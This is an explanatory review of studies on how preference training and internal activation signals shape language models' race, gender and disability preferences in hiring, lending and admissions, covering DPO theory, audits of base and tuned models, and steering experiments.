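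Some models seem to have beliefs about bias that they could correct for. Bhargava and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 which of two equally qualified technicians an employer was likely to pick for an interview. It predicted the candidate from the privileged group and cited documented discrimination. When the researchers asked whom the employer should pick, it chose the other candidate. This is a single example, and GPT-5.5 treated the same two candidates equally on both questions.

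Even in people, correction can be hard to distinguish from shifting standards. Education Week (2017) describes a study in which more than 600 mostly White educators chose students for a hypothetical honor society. They accepted Black applicants with slightly weaker academic records than White applicants, although they showed the same unconscious pro-White bias as the general population. One of the researchers suggested that the educators had compared Black applicants only with what they expected of Black students. They may instead have been trying to make honors classes more diverse.

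### How ratings change a model

In preference training, the people who rate answers may hold the mistaken belief, while the model makes the adjustment. A common method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. Suppose two answers differ only in whether they recommend a woman or an otherwise identical man. If DPO runs until it can improve no further, standard theory gives

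$$\text{odds}_{\text{tuned}}=\text{odds}_{\text{base}}\times\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Here the odds are those of recommending the woman, and *p* is the share of ratings that prefer that answer. The setting β controls how closely training keeps the model to its starting point, and a lower β allows more change. If 55 percent of ratings prefer the woman, the results are:

| Base model recommends the woman | Tuned, β = 0.5 | Tuned, β = 0.25 |
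|---|---|---|
| 40% of the time | 50% | 60% |
| 52% of the time | 62% | 71% |

The same slightly uneven ratings can therefore remove a bias, overcorrect it or amplify an existing preference. Neutral ratings (*p* = 0.5) would leave the base model's odds unchanged, so removing a bias requires ratings that favor the disadvantaged group by the right amount. Real training usually stops before this limit, so the figures show only what is possible.

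*BA-DPO* (2026) confirms that models absorb biases in ratings. The study planted several biases in a set of ratings, including a preference for answers signed with names from a particular group. The starting model used each group's names equally often, so any later imbalance had to come from preference training. Every model trained with DPO absorbed the planted biases, in every setting tested. A modified version of DPO that estimates the raters' bias and adjusts for it removed most of the effect. The experiment measured signatures, not decisions about applicants, but it isolates the effect of preference training, which comparisons of base models with finished ones cannot do.

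### Overshoot in course admissions

Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, found an overshoot as training progressed. They trained an Anthropic model with 175 billion parameters on human ratings and tested it at intervals between 50 and 1,000 training steps. The model advised a law professor on whether to admit students to a popular course. Each prompt gave a student's race, sex, grades and law school entrance exam score, taken from a 1990s survey of US law students. The researchers changed only the race and compared the probability that the model would answer "yes".

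| Prompt | After 50 steps | Equal treatment reached | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | Black students disfavored | Never | Black students still disfavored, but less |
| With an instruction to ignore race and gender | 15 points against Black students | About 600 steps | 10 points in favor of Black students |
| With the instruction and written reasoning | About 5 points against Black students | About 200 steps | Black students favored |

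When the prompt asked for decisions "in no way based on the race or gender of the student", further training produced a growing preference for Black students, which is overcorrection in the directional sense. Without that instruction, the same training only reduced the bias against them.

Under correction theory, the model may have adjusted too much because the instruction warned of a bias without giving its size, and training had made the model more responsive to all kinds of instructions. The result does not directly explain the 2026 audits, in which models favored Black applicants without any such instruction. It also comes from one training run at each model size, and Ganguli and colleagues did not report results for a version from before the ratings-based training.

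### Ten pairs of hiring models

Wang and colleagues tested 20 tuned models and 9 base models on 177 occupations, which cover nearly half of US employment. For each occupation, they generated 100 candidates from government data on the education, experience and skills it usually requires. They made eight versions of each candidate, one for every combination of male or female, Black or White, and disabled or nondisabled. Each model chose between two candidates with different qualifications 400 times per occupation, or 70,800 times in all.

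All 20 tuned models favored women, and 18 favored Black candidates. On average, they selected Black candidates 8 percent more often than otherwise identical White ones. Disabled candidates did better with some models and worse with others, but on average the models selected them 6 percent less often.

The next table covers the ten matched pairs. Each weight is the change in the log-odds of selection. The tuned weight is the base weight plus the tuning effect that Wang and colleagues published.

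| Attribute | Base weight | Tuned weight | Tuned divided by base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | +0.026 | +0.126 | 4.95 |
| Black | +0.019 | +0.096 | 5.13 |
| Disabled | −0.035 | −0.087 | 2.52 |
| One more year of education | +0.021 | +0.097 | 4.52 |
| One more year of experience | +0.094 | +0.399 | 4.26 |
| General skills, one standard deviation | +0.074 | +0.304 | 4.10 |
| Grade point average, one standard deviation | +0.142 | +0.496 | 3.49 |
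| Technology skills | +0.088 | +0.295 | 3.35 |

On average, the base models already favored women and Black candidates and disfavored disabled ones, and tuning amplified all three preferences. The base models chose a woman over an otherwise identical man about 50.6% of the time, and the tuned models did so 53.2% of the time. The rate of choosing a disabled candidate over a nondisabled one fell from 49.1% to 47.8%.

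These results count against overcorrection as the general explanation, because on average these models had no bias against women or Black candidates before preference training. They don't rule it out for particular models, since the base versions of Gemma 3 and Granite 4 disfavored Black applicants by about 7 points in the hiring comparisons by Bone and colleagues. Wang and colleagues compared only models from the Llama, Qwen and Olmo families, and other base models may start with different preferences.

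The base models' preference for Black candidates is also uncertain. When Wang and colleagues reanalyzed all nine base models with two other statistical methods, the estimate fell from 0.019 to 0.010 with one method and 0.004 with the other, both barely distinguishable from zero. Tuning may therefore have created most of the racial preference instead of amplifying one the base models already had.

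### Growth relative to qualifications

Wang and colleagues report that tuning increased the advantage of women by 396 percent, the advantage of Black candidates by 413 percent, and the disability penalty by 152 percent. But it also increased the weights on qualifications by 235 to 352 percent. The base models' weights were all small because the models chose nearly at random. If tuning had only made their choices more consistent, every weight would have grown by the same factor.

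Dividing each group's growth by the growth of a qualification removes this common factor. The weight on being female grew 4.95 times, while the weights on qualifications grew between 3.35 and 4.52 times:

$$\frac{4.95}{4.52}\approx1.10\qquad\qquad\frac{4.95}{3.35}\approx1.48$$

Relative to qualifications, the advantage grew by 10 to 48 percent for women and by 14 to 53 percent for Black candidates, while the penalty for disabled candidates shrank by 25 to 44 percent.

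In the base models, being a woman helped an applicant as much as 1.2 extra years of education, compared with 1.3 in the tuned models. Being Black helped as much as 0.9 extra years before tuning and 1.0 afterwards. Being disabled hurt an applicant as much as having 1.6 fewer years of education before tuning and 0.9 fewer afterwards.

The relative increases for women and Black candidates may not be real. The base weight for women has a 95 percent interval from about 0.017 to 0.034, so its growth factor could be from 3.7 to 7.5, even if the tuned weight is treated as exact. That range includes the growth factors for the weights on education, experience and general skills. The relative decline for disability has better support, because the same calculation gives a range of 2.0 to 3.3, just below the growth factor for every qualification.

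When two candidates are equally qualified, the absolute figures apply, and group membership affects the outcome more after tuning, as Wang and colleagues report. When one candidate is better qualified, the relative figures apply. The chance that group membership outweighs the difference in qualifications has changed much less, and for disability it has probably fallen. This relative comparison assumes that the base models' small preferences were part of a weak but genuine assessment of the candidates. If they came from something else, such as a tendency to choose the answer after certain words, there is less reason to expect them to grow along with the qualification weights.

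### Differences between occupations

The stereotype content model predicts that women do better in jobs thought to suit them, and the base models showed some sign of this. At average pay, women had no advantage over men in the occupations with the fewest women and an advantage of about 5 percent in those with the most. After tuning, their advantage was about 12 percent in the first group and 16 percent in the second. Tuning added a preference for women in nearly every kind of job, including those that men usually do.

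In the tuned models, women's advantage grew with pay, the opposite of what the theory suggests. If better-paid jobs demand more competence, and people see women as less competent than men, the advantage should shrink as pay rises. In an occupation with an average share of women, it rose from about 10 percent when pay was one standard deviation below the mean to 15 percent when pay was one standard deviation above. The base models showed no clear pattern by pay. The advantage for Black candidates also seemed to rise with pay, but this result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051).

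The disability penalty was about 4 percent in the occupations with the fewest disabled workers and 9 percent in those with the most. The base models showed no such pattern. A model that favored candidates who resembled an occupation's typical workers would penalize disabled candidates most in the occupations with the fewest disabled workers. The penalty did not depend on pay.

Wang and colleagues found no significant interaction between gender, race and disability. The preferences added up, so a Black woman had roughly the combined advantage of being Black and being a woman. By contrast, in the résumé audit that Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite, models gave Black men lower scores and Black women higher ones.

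### Returns to credentials

The tuned models gave skills more weight when the candidate belonged to a marginalized group. A one-standard-deviation increase in general skills added 0.19 to the log-odds for a White, nondisabled man and 0.32 for an otherwise identical woman. The increases for Black and disabled candidates were about as large as for women. Women and Black candidates also gained more from each year of experience, while disabled candidates gained slightly less.

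Résumés without work experience had no job descriptions, so they also lacked information about the candidates' general skills. With these résumés, the advantage for women fell from 0.136 to 0.096, and the disability penalty grew from 0.072 to 0.121. The advantage for Black candidates fell by 0.019, which could be due to chance.

Women gained most when they had strong evidence of skill, and disabled candidates lost most when they had none. This is the reverse of shifting standards theory, which predicts a lower bar for showing promise and a higher bar for proving ability. Wang and colleagues compare the results with two patterns in human labor markets. Some employers infer more ability from a credential when someone from a marginalized group holds it, and some assume the worst of such applicants when information is missing.

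The extra reward that tuning introduced was much larger than the penalty for missing information. For a candidate with average qualifications, the reward raised the log-odds by 0.140 for women, 0.061 for Black candidates and 0.037 for disabled candidates. The penalty lowered the log-odds by only 0.011 to 0.015 on average.

### Comparison with employers

Wang and colleagues compare the tuned models with a meta-analysis of 169 hiring experiments conducted in several countries between 2005 and 2020. The figures show how much more or less often each group received a positive response.

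| Comparison | Human employers | Tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Women relative to men | 4% more | 13% more |
| Black relative to White candidates | 32% fewer | 9% more |
| Disabled relative to nondisabled candidates | 41% fewer | 6% fewer |

The reversal on race is clear, but its size depends on which employers the models are compared with. In the Fortune 500 experiment by Kline and colleagues, the log ratio was about −0.09, about as large as the models' +0.088 but in the opposite direction. For disability, another experiment found a penalty of 26 percent instead of 41. The tasks also differed. Employers could call back both applicants or neither, and usually had to infer race from a name, while the models had to pick one of two candidates whose résumés stated their race.

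### Why disability might be different

Wang and colleagues trace the models' treatment of disability to the training data. Of the models they tested, only the Olmo 3 family has fully public training data. They searched 110,295 safety-related examples from the data used to tune the Olmo 3 models and found that 4.6 percent mentioned disability, 5.1 percent race and 5.8 percent gender. The differences were larger among examples that argued for a group's equal standing, where disability appeared 34 percent less often than gender and 40 percent less often than race.

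In the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, they also changed one candidate's label, for instance from nondisabled to disabled, and measured how far this moved the model's internal state toward choosing that candidate. They compared this effect between the base and tuned versions at each layer. At the final layer, tuning shifted the effect of the label by +0.440 for Black candidates, +0.267 for women and −0.083 for disabled candidates. Averaged over all layers, the shift was also least favorable for disability in a smaller Olmo model and in the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5.

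This explanation is plausible but weakly supported. With only three groups, many things could explain why disability came last. The explanation also doesn't fit the order of the other two groups. Race has more content about equal standing than gender does, yet tuning increased the advantage for women more than the one for Black candidates across the ten pairs. In addition, the examples come from supervised fine-tuning rather than preference training. Finally, if the disability penalty should be measured against the growth in qualification weights, it shrank, so there may be less to explain.

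Ganguli and colleagues suggested a similar explanation in 2023. Their models gave fewer stereotyped answers about gender, race and sexual orientation than about age, disability or nationality. They guessed that people who tried to provoke harmful answers during training had concentrated on the first three. Adding examples about disability to the tuning data while leaving everything else unchanged would test both explanations.

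### Experiments that change the training

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, planted a gender bias in preference judgments about job recommendations to see how far it would spread. A model had to suggest one of two occupations, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men, to a person whose name and pronouns indicated gender. The researchers changed a growing share of the judgments to favor the stereotyped suggestion. They trained a reward model, which scores answers, on these judgments, and then fine-tuned a language model on the answers the reward model scored highest.

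With an ordinary neural reward model, more bias in the judgments produced more stereotyped job recommendations. It also produced more stereotyped film recommendations, although the planted bias concerned only jobs. The three models tested, GPT-OSS, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, gave similar results.

Gaebler and colleagues also built a reward model that scored answers only on a fixed list of behaviors, such as accuracy and avoiding harm. The list included treating people differently by demographic group, but not which group benefited. The reward model could therefore hardly learn to prefer stereotyped answers, and the planted bias barely affected the language model.

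The experiment shows that biased judgments about one task can affect another, which makes a preference for women across hiring and lending easier to explain. But the planted bias followed stereotypes instead of opposing them, and recommending jobs to a person is different from choosing between applicants. Fine-tuning on the best-scored answers is also weaker than some other training methods, and Gaebler and colleagues say stronger methods might have different effects.

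An earlier comparison suggests that the choice of training method matters less than one might expect. In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B on Anthropic's ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness with three methods: DPO, the similar ORPO, and RLOO, in which a reward model scores answers the model writes during training. They measured which traits and jobs the model associated with African American English (covert bias) and with explicit racial labels (overt bias).

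None of the methods changed the covert associations much. Longer training, two other sets of ratings and ratings translated into African American English did not help either. Overt associations changed more, which fits the idea that training affects responses to explicit labels most.

DPO changed the model less when supervised fine-tuning came first. DPO alone shifted the model's associations between traits and racial labels by 0.365 on average, compared with 0.032 when fine-tuning came first. These averages combine good and bad traits, so they measure how much the model changed but not whether it became fairer. Developers usually fine-tune a model before preference training. If the result holds more widely, the preferences of finished models may come largely from fine-tuning, and preference training may not be the cause of the changes that Wang and colleagues found.

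### Is the correction specific to a domain?

None of these studies shows that preference training corrects bias differently in hiring, lending and admissions. Showing that would require testing a base model and its tuned version on at least two of these decisions with the same response format. Wang and colleagues and Bone and colleagues compared base and tuned models only on hiring, and Ganguli and colleagues studied only course admissions. In Tripathy and Buckmann's lending test, the base version of Gemma 3 approved every mortgage, so the test revealed no group preference to compare with the tuned version's.

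Arcuschin and colleagues proposed two tests of overcorrection. One compares a base model with its tuned counterpart. The other checks whether a preference for women holds in male-dominated jobs such as engineering as well as in female-dominated jobs such as nursing. Wang and colleagues' data nearly allow both tests for hiring. The preference for women holds across occupations, as would be expected from a general correction, but the base models did not start with a preference for men.

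Other results suggest that preference training does not shift a model's preferences by the same amount in every setting. In Ganguli and colleagues' model, training on the same ratings reduced stereotyped answers to ambiguous questions, reversed the racial gap in admissions when the prompt included the instruction, and had no clear effect on which pronouns the model gave to different occupations, though these tests differed in form as well as subject. Kitahara and Yamaguchi found that the wording of the job advertisement nearly removed an advantage for Black candidates, so the size of the preference depends on context even within hiring.

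Bhargava and colleagues tested only tuned models, in six domains. When deciding, the models treated candidates equally far more often in customer service and criminal justice than in hiring and housing. This gap may come from the prompts rather than the domains, because the hiring and housing prompts told the models to pick one candidate, while the others let them give both the same outcome. A better test would give lending, admissions and hiring applications to the published snapshots of Olmo 3 and ask the same yes-or-no question each time. It would show at which training step each preference appears and whether that step differs by domain.

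### Fault or remedy

Whether "overcorrection" is a mistake depends on what the decision should achieve. The case against favoring a disadvantaged group starts from equal treatment. If two applicants have identical qualifications, only group membership can explain a different decision, and US law on disparate treatment generally forbids employers to decide on that basis. The rejected applicant is also harmed despite not having caused the original disadvantage.

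Critics can also object to how the preference came about. A university or employer that adopts affirmative action can say what the policy is for, defend it and end it, but someone who uses a tuned model may not know that it has a preference. Wang and colleagues add that a minority of employers account for most human hiring discrimination, so regulators can in principle deal with it firm by firm. But they found similar preferences in models from every developer they tested.

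Defenders reply that applicants with identical applications may have had different circumstances. Someone who earned the same grades despite worse schools or discrimination may be more able, so a decision that ignores group membership could underrate that person. Bhargava and colleagues, who use equal treatment as their own standard, acknowledge that supporters of affirmative action could require a preference for the marginalized candidate. Followers of the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that inequalities must benefit the worst off, could also require it. Ganguli and colleagues take no position, but say that favoring Black students may be desirable where a decision is meant to correct historical injustice and local law allows it.

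Evidence on whether people from disadvantaged groups go on to outperform others with the same credentials could settle part of this dispute. If they do, some preference for them makes decisions more accurate. Wang and colleagues leave open whether the models' inferences about applicants are accurate. The argument for using preferences to offset discrimination elsewhere is much stronger for race than for gender, because employers in the meta-analysis already responded slightly more often to women than to men.

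Disability is the hardest case for both sides. Equal treatment is a disputed standard for disabled workers, since US law requires employers to make reasonable accommodations for them, which can mean treating them differently. But the tuned models' average penalty for disabled candidates is hard to defend on either view. A remedy meant to offset hiring discrimination would presumably start with disabled people, because employers penalized them most in the meta-analysis. Yet they are the only one of the three groups that the tuned models still disadvantage.

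## Evidence from inside the models

A model that approves White and Black applicants equally often may have no information about their race, or it may have the information without using it. Researchers can't tell which is true by auditing its decisions. With open models, whose internal workings anyone can inspect, they can look for the information and then change it to see whether the decisions change too.

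### Finding and changing a direction

As a language model processes an application, each of its layers turns every word into a long list of numbers, known as activations. Tripathy and Buckmann recorded this list at the end of each mortgage prompt, where the model is about to answer. For every pair of applications, they subtracted the numbers for the White name from those for the Black name, then averaged over all *N* pairs:

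$$\mu=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_{i,\text{Black}}-h_{i,\text{White}}\right)$$

Here *h* is the list of activations for one application. The two applications in a pair differ only in the name, so μ should capture the effect of the name. μ can be pictured as a direction, and moving an application's activations along it makes them more like those of an application with a Black name. Researchers can find a direction for gender in the same way.

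They can then add a multiple of the direction, which steers the model toward one group. They can also erase the direction, which sets every application to zero along it, or neutralize it, which sets every application to the midpoint between the two groups:

$$v'=v-(v\cdot u-b)\,u$$

In this formula, *v* is the activations, *u* is the direction scaled to length 1, *v·u* is the application's position along it, and *b* is the midpoint. If applications with White names average 7 along the direction and those with Black names average 3, neutralizing moves every application to 5, while erasing moves them all to 0, far from where any normal application falls.

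Adding a direction that represents a group to a model's activations shows that the group signal can affect decisions, but not whether it does so in normal use. Researchers can test that by neutralizing the signal, provided the edit changes nothing else.

### Equal mortgage approvals

In the mortgage test, Gemma 3 approved 27.27 percent of the 1,500 applications with White names and 27.13 percent of those with Black names, and was about equally confident in both sets of answers. But its activations differed by race. The size of the average difference rose from near zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the next-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last.

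Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the model amplifies racial information and then suppresses it before answering. The amplification may be smaller than it looks, because the difference was about 1 percent of the size of the activations at both layer 24 and layer 46. Most of its growth between those layers seems to reflect general growth in the activations.

The steering test used 100 pairs, in which Gemma had approved 32 applications with White names and 31 with Black names. Adding 40 times the average difference at a layer between 18 and 24 turned nearly all of the 32 White-name approvals into denials. Pushing Black-name applications toward the White average changed few decisions, and no push in either direction turned many denials into approvals.

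A strong signal for "Black" can lower approvals in Gemma 3, which is the direction the stereotype content model predicts for lending. But the signal was far stronger than anything a name produces. It was forty times a difference of 1 percent, or about 40 percent of the size of the activations. A disturbance that large might simply push the model toward its more common answer, denial.

Two results count against this explanation. Approved applications with Black names were much less sensitive to a push toward White. Placebo directions, made from pairs of names from the same race, also flipped far fewer approvals. However, the placebo directions were much shorter, so they gave a weaker push at the same multiplier. A random direction of equal length would be a stricter control.

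The asymmetry also depends on the model. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 treated the two groups equally in its decisions too, but steering changed its decisions most for applications with Black names. Steering did not reliably reverse Llama 3.1's decisions. At the layers where steering had any effect, the model often stopped giving either of the two permitted answers.

Ordinary text can also bring out a racial gap in Gemma 3. Tripathy and Buckmann had another model search for instructions that would lower Gemma's approvals for Black names. In four runs, it found instructions that did not mention race but produced gaps of roughly 2 to 28 percentage points on new applications. Some of these instructions told Gemma to consider the applicant's name, so the gaps they produced don't reflect only a hidden preference.

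### Hiring details that bring out a preference

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found gaps without searching for them. They gave models 111 real IT résumés with names and pronouns that signaled race and gender. In the simple version of the test, all four open models had race gaps below 2 percentage points. The realistic version added an employer's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page.

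With these details, every model favored Black candidates over White ones and women over men, by up to 12 points. Mistral Small's race gap rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed race gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when these closed models reasoned in writing before answering, but returned when the prompt also told them to be highly selective.

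The careers page in the main test came from Meta and included language about diversity. The preferences were about as large when that language was removed. Every prompt also contained an anti-bias instruction, which is another possible cause. In the course admissions experiment by Ganguli and colleagues, a similar instruction led to a preference for Black students. But the simple version used the same instructions, so they can't explain the difference between the two versions by themselves.

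Karvonen and Marks then neutralized the race and gender directions in the open models. They computed these directions from a separate set of invented scenarios and applied the edit to every word at every layer. The remaining gaps were usually below 1 point and always below 2.5. The edit also reduced a preference for candidates affiliated with Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over those affiliated with Georgetown or Emory, even though they had not used college names to compute the race direction.

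This is better evidence than the mortgage experiment that such signals ordinarily influence decisions, because the edit removes a signal that was already in the model. But the edit had side effects. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. In the realistic setting, the share of candidates that the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 accepted rose from 53.5 to 67.0 percent.

Closing the gaps does not seem enough to explain a rise of 13.5 points. Raising everyone to the level of the most favored group would raise the average by half the race gap plus half the gender gap, which is at most about 12 points given the reported gaps. The edit probably also changed other parts of the model's assessment. Erasing the directions was worse, because it left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

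Neutralizing race and gender doesn't show why those signals affect hiring. Under the stereotype content model, the explanation would be perceived competence, which *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* partly tests. It derived an expertise direction from statements by experts, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years," and statements by novices. Adding this direction raised a small Gemma 2 model's hiring rate from 49.6 to 74.6 percent, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 24.8 percent.

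An internal signal of competence can therefore influence hiring, as the theory requires. But these models did not significantly favor any group in hiring, so there was no group preference for the signal to explain. In Llama 3, rejected candidates often scored higher on expertise than accepted ones.

### Steering in four kinds of decision

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, applied the same method to criminal verdicts, credit scoring, university admissions and medical questions. They derived a gender direction from sentences that reflect gender stereotypes, and a race direction from texts in African American and White mainstream English. They moved each case to a neutral point on the direction, pushed it toward either end by varying amounts, and measured how quickly the outcome changed as the push grew.

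The table shows the estimated change, in percentage points, for a push from neutral to the named end. For a bad credit rating or a conviction, a positive figure is a disadvantage.

| Outcome and push | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction, toward Black | +3.21 | +6.61 | +2.25 |
| Bad credit rating, toward female | −5.11 | −2.36 | −1.17 |
| Admission, toward female | −0.21 | +1.44 | +0.22 |
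| Admission, toward Black | −0.15 | −1.31 | +0.88 |

Steering toward "Black" raised convictions in all three models, and by nearly 20 points in Saul-7B, a model trained on legal texts. Steering toward "female" helped credit applicants in all three models and in a finance model. The admissions effects were small and varied in sign. With a race direction from a different set of texts, the effect in Llama changed from −0.15 to +0.25. Most effects on accuracy in the medical task were below 1 point.

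The verdicts show how much the choice of cue matters. When the prompt stated the defendant's race, all four models convicted Black defendants 6 to 15 percentage points less often than White ones. Cyberey and colleagues take such conflicts as evidence that text audits are unreliable, but text audits and activation measurements may instead measure different things. Tuning may have made the models more lenient toward people described as Black, while activations associated with dialect still carry a negative stereotype. A direction derived from dialect may also reflect informality or schooling.

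The gender result has better support from ordinary text. When credit applicants had names that belong almost exclusively to one sex, Llama's rate of bad ratings was 4.26 points lower for women than for men, close to the steering estimate of 5.11. Stating that an applicant was female lowered the rate by only 0.69 points.

Cyberey and colleagues also checked whether steering disturbed other information by measuring the share of the variation in the output that each financial detail explained. On a scale from 0 to 1, steering changed this share by at most 0.01 for the five most important details, whereas adding names changed it by up to 0.07. In admissions, steering reduced the weight of grades in Ministral from 0.63 to as low as 0.58. These disturbances are small, but the check covers only details the researchers chose to vary.

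### Does training remove group information?

All these experiments found race or gender information in tuned models, so training had not removed it. To learn what training changed, researchers need to compare base and tuned versions. Tripathy and Buckmann had no usable base model, so their results show that a tuned model can contain information about race and still approve racial groups equally, but not that tuning weakened the effect of that information on approvals.

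Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, made the comparison for Llama 3 with 9,232 prompts. Direct prompts asked the model whether it agreed with a link, such as one between "black" and "revolver". Indirect prompts, based on the association tests described earlier, asked it to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet". In the 70-billion-parameter model, tuning cut agreement with stereotyped statements from 49.6 to 8.1 percent but raised stereotyped pairings from 64.1 to 91.4 percent, where chance would give 50.

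To find out why, the researchers looked inside the 8-billion-parameter version. They copied the activations for "black" and "white" from the pairing prompts into another prompt, which asked whether a hidden word referred to race or color. The copied activations shifted the tuned model's answer toward color but left the base model nearly balanced between the two answers. With names such as DeShawn and Jake, the tuned model's answer shifted strongly toward race, much more than the base model's did.

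Sun and colleagues suggest that a tuned model's safeguards against stereotypes work only when it detects that race is involved. To test this, they replaced the activations for "black" and "white" with ones from a phrase clearly about race. Stereotyped pairings fell from 97.3 to 71.2 percent, and the replacement worked best in the early layers. Fine-tuning the model on 431 examples that treated the words as racial lowered the figure to 42.4 percent.

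These interventions support the explanation, but some of the pairings may have little to do with race. Sun and colleagues count any association that someone could plausibly read as racial, and people also associate the color black with guilt and danger. When the prompt said the words were colors, the tuned 70-billion-parameter model gave the "stereotyped" answer 93.6 percent of the time.

Job and loan applications also rarely use "black" so ambiguously. When the prompts used racially distinctive names, the same tuned model made stereotyped pairings 38.5 percent of the time, which is below chance. It therefore leaned slightly against the stereotype, as most newer models do in hiring.

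Tuning therefore seems to make Llama 3 less likely to register race when a word is ambiguous and more likely to do so when a name signals it. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) found similar internal gender associations in the base and tuned versions of models that process images, and concluded that tuning amplified an existing imbalance.

In the Olmo 3 model that Wang and colleagues examined, tuning moved the internal effect of "Black" and "female" toward hiring, mainly in the deeper layers. The evidence fits a change in when models use group information, and whom it helps, better than a uniform reduction in its influence.

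### Does one signal act alike in different domains?

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, tested whether a race signal found in university admissions also worked in hiring. They searched a small Gemma model for a set of 500 directions, rather than a single one, such that copying the model's values along them from one application to another would change the decision as changing the applicant's name would.

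When names indicated applicants' race, this model admitted 62.0 percent of White applicants and 49.8 percent of Black applicants. Replacing the model's race signal with its average across groups reduced a measure of racial inequality in admissions by 57 percent. The signal found in admissions also transferred to hiring, where averaging it changed the rates from 70.5 percent for White candidates and 60.8 percent for Black candidates to 70.8 and 70.0 percent.

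The transfer failed when the admissions prompt changed. When the researchers presented the profile as a list instead of a paragraph, the same edit cut the overall acceptance rate from about 41 percent to 4 percent. When the prompt stated the applicant's race instead of giving a name, the edit worked no better than averaging all the activations at that layer. In Llama 3.2, the signal hardly transferred.

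Stating race also reversed Gemma's preference. The model admitted 57.0 percent of applicants labeled Black and 18.8 percent of those labeled White. So in this small, older model, how race was indicated mattered more than whether the decision was about university admission or hiring.

A successful transfer does not show that a model favors the same group in both domains. If the model stores race in the same way in both, neutralizing it can reduce bias in each, even if the signal helps Black applicants in one and hurts them in the other. Nguyen and Tan found the same direction in Gemma's admissions and hiring decisions. But when Cyberey and colleagues steered models with a gender direction, it consistently helped women in credit scoring and had no consistent effect in admissions. They did not test the race direction on credit.

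In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the same signal may have opposite effects in hiring and lending. In the hiring test by Karvonen and Marks, neutralizing race and gender nearly removed an advantage for Black candidates. In the mortgage test, pushing the model toward "Black" led to denials. This contrast could come from the domain or from the methods, since the push in the mortgage test was 40 times the usual difference and may have effects that the usual difference lacks.

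No study has yet applied the same race and gender directions to lending, admissions and hiring in one model. The internal studies of these decisions cover only a few open models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Outside researchers can't run these studies on closed models such as Claude or GPT, and because Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 show opposite asymmetries, it is risky to assume that closed models work the same way as the open ones.
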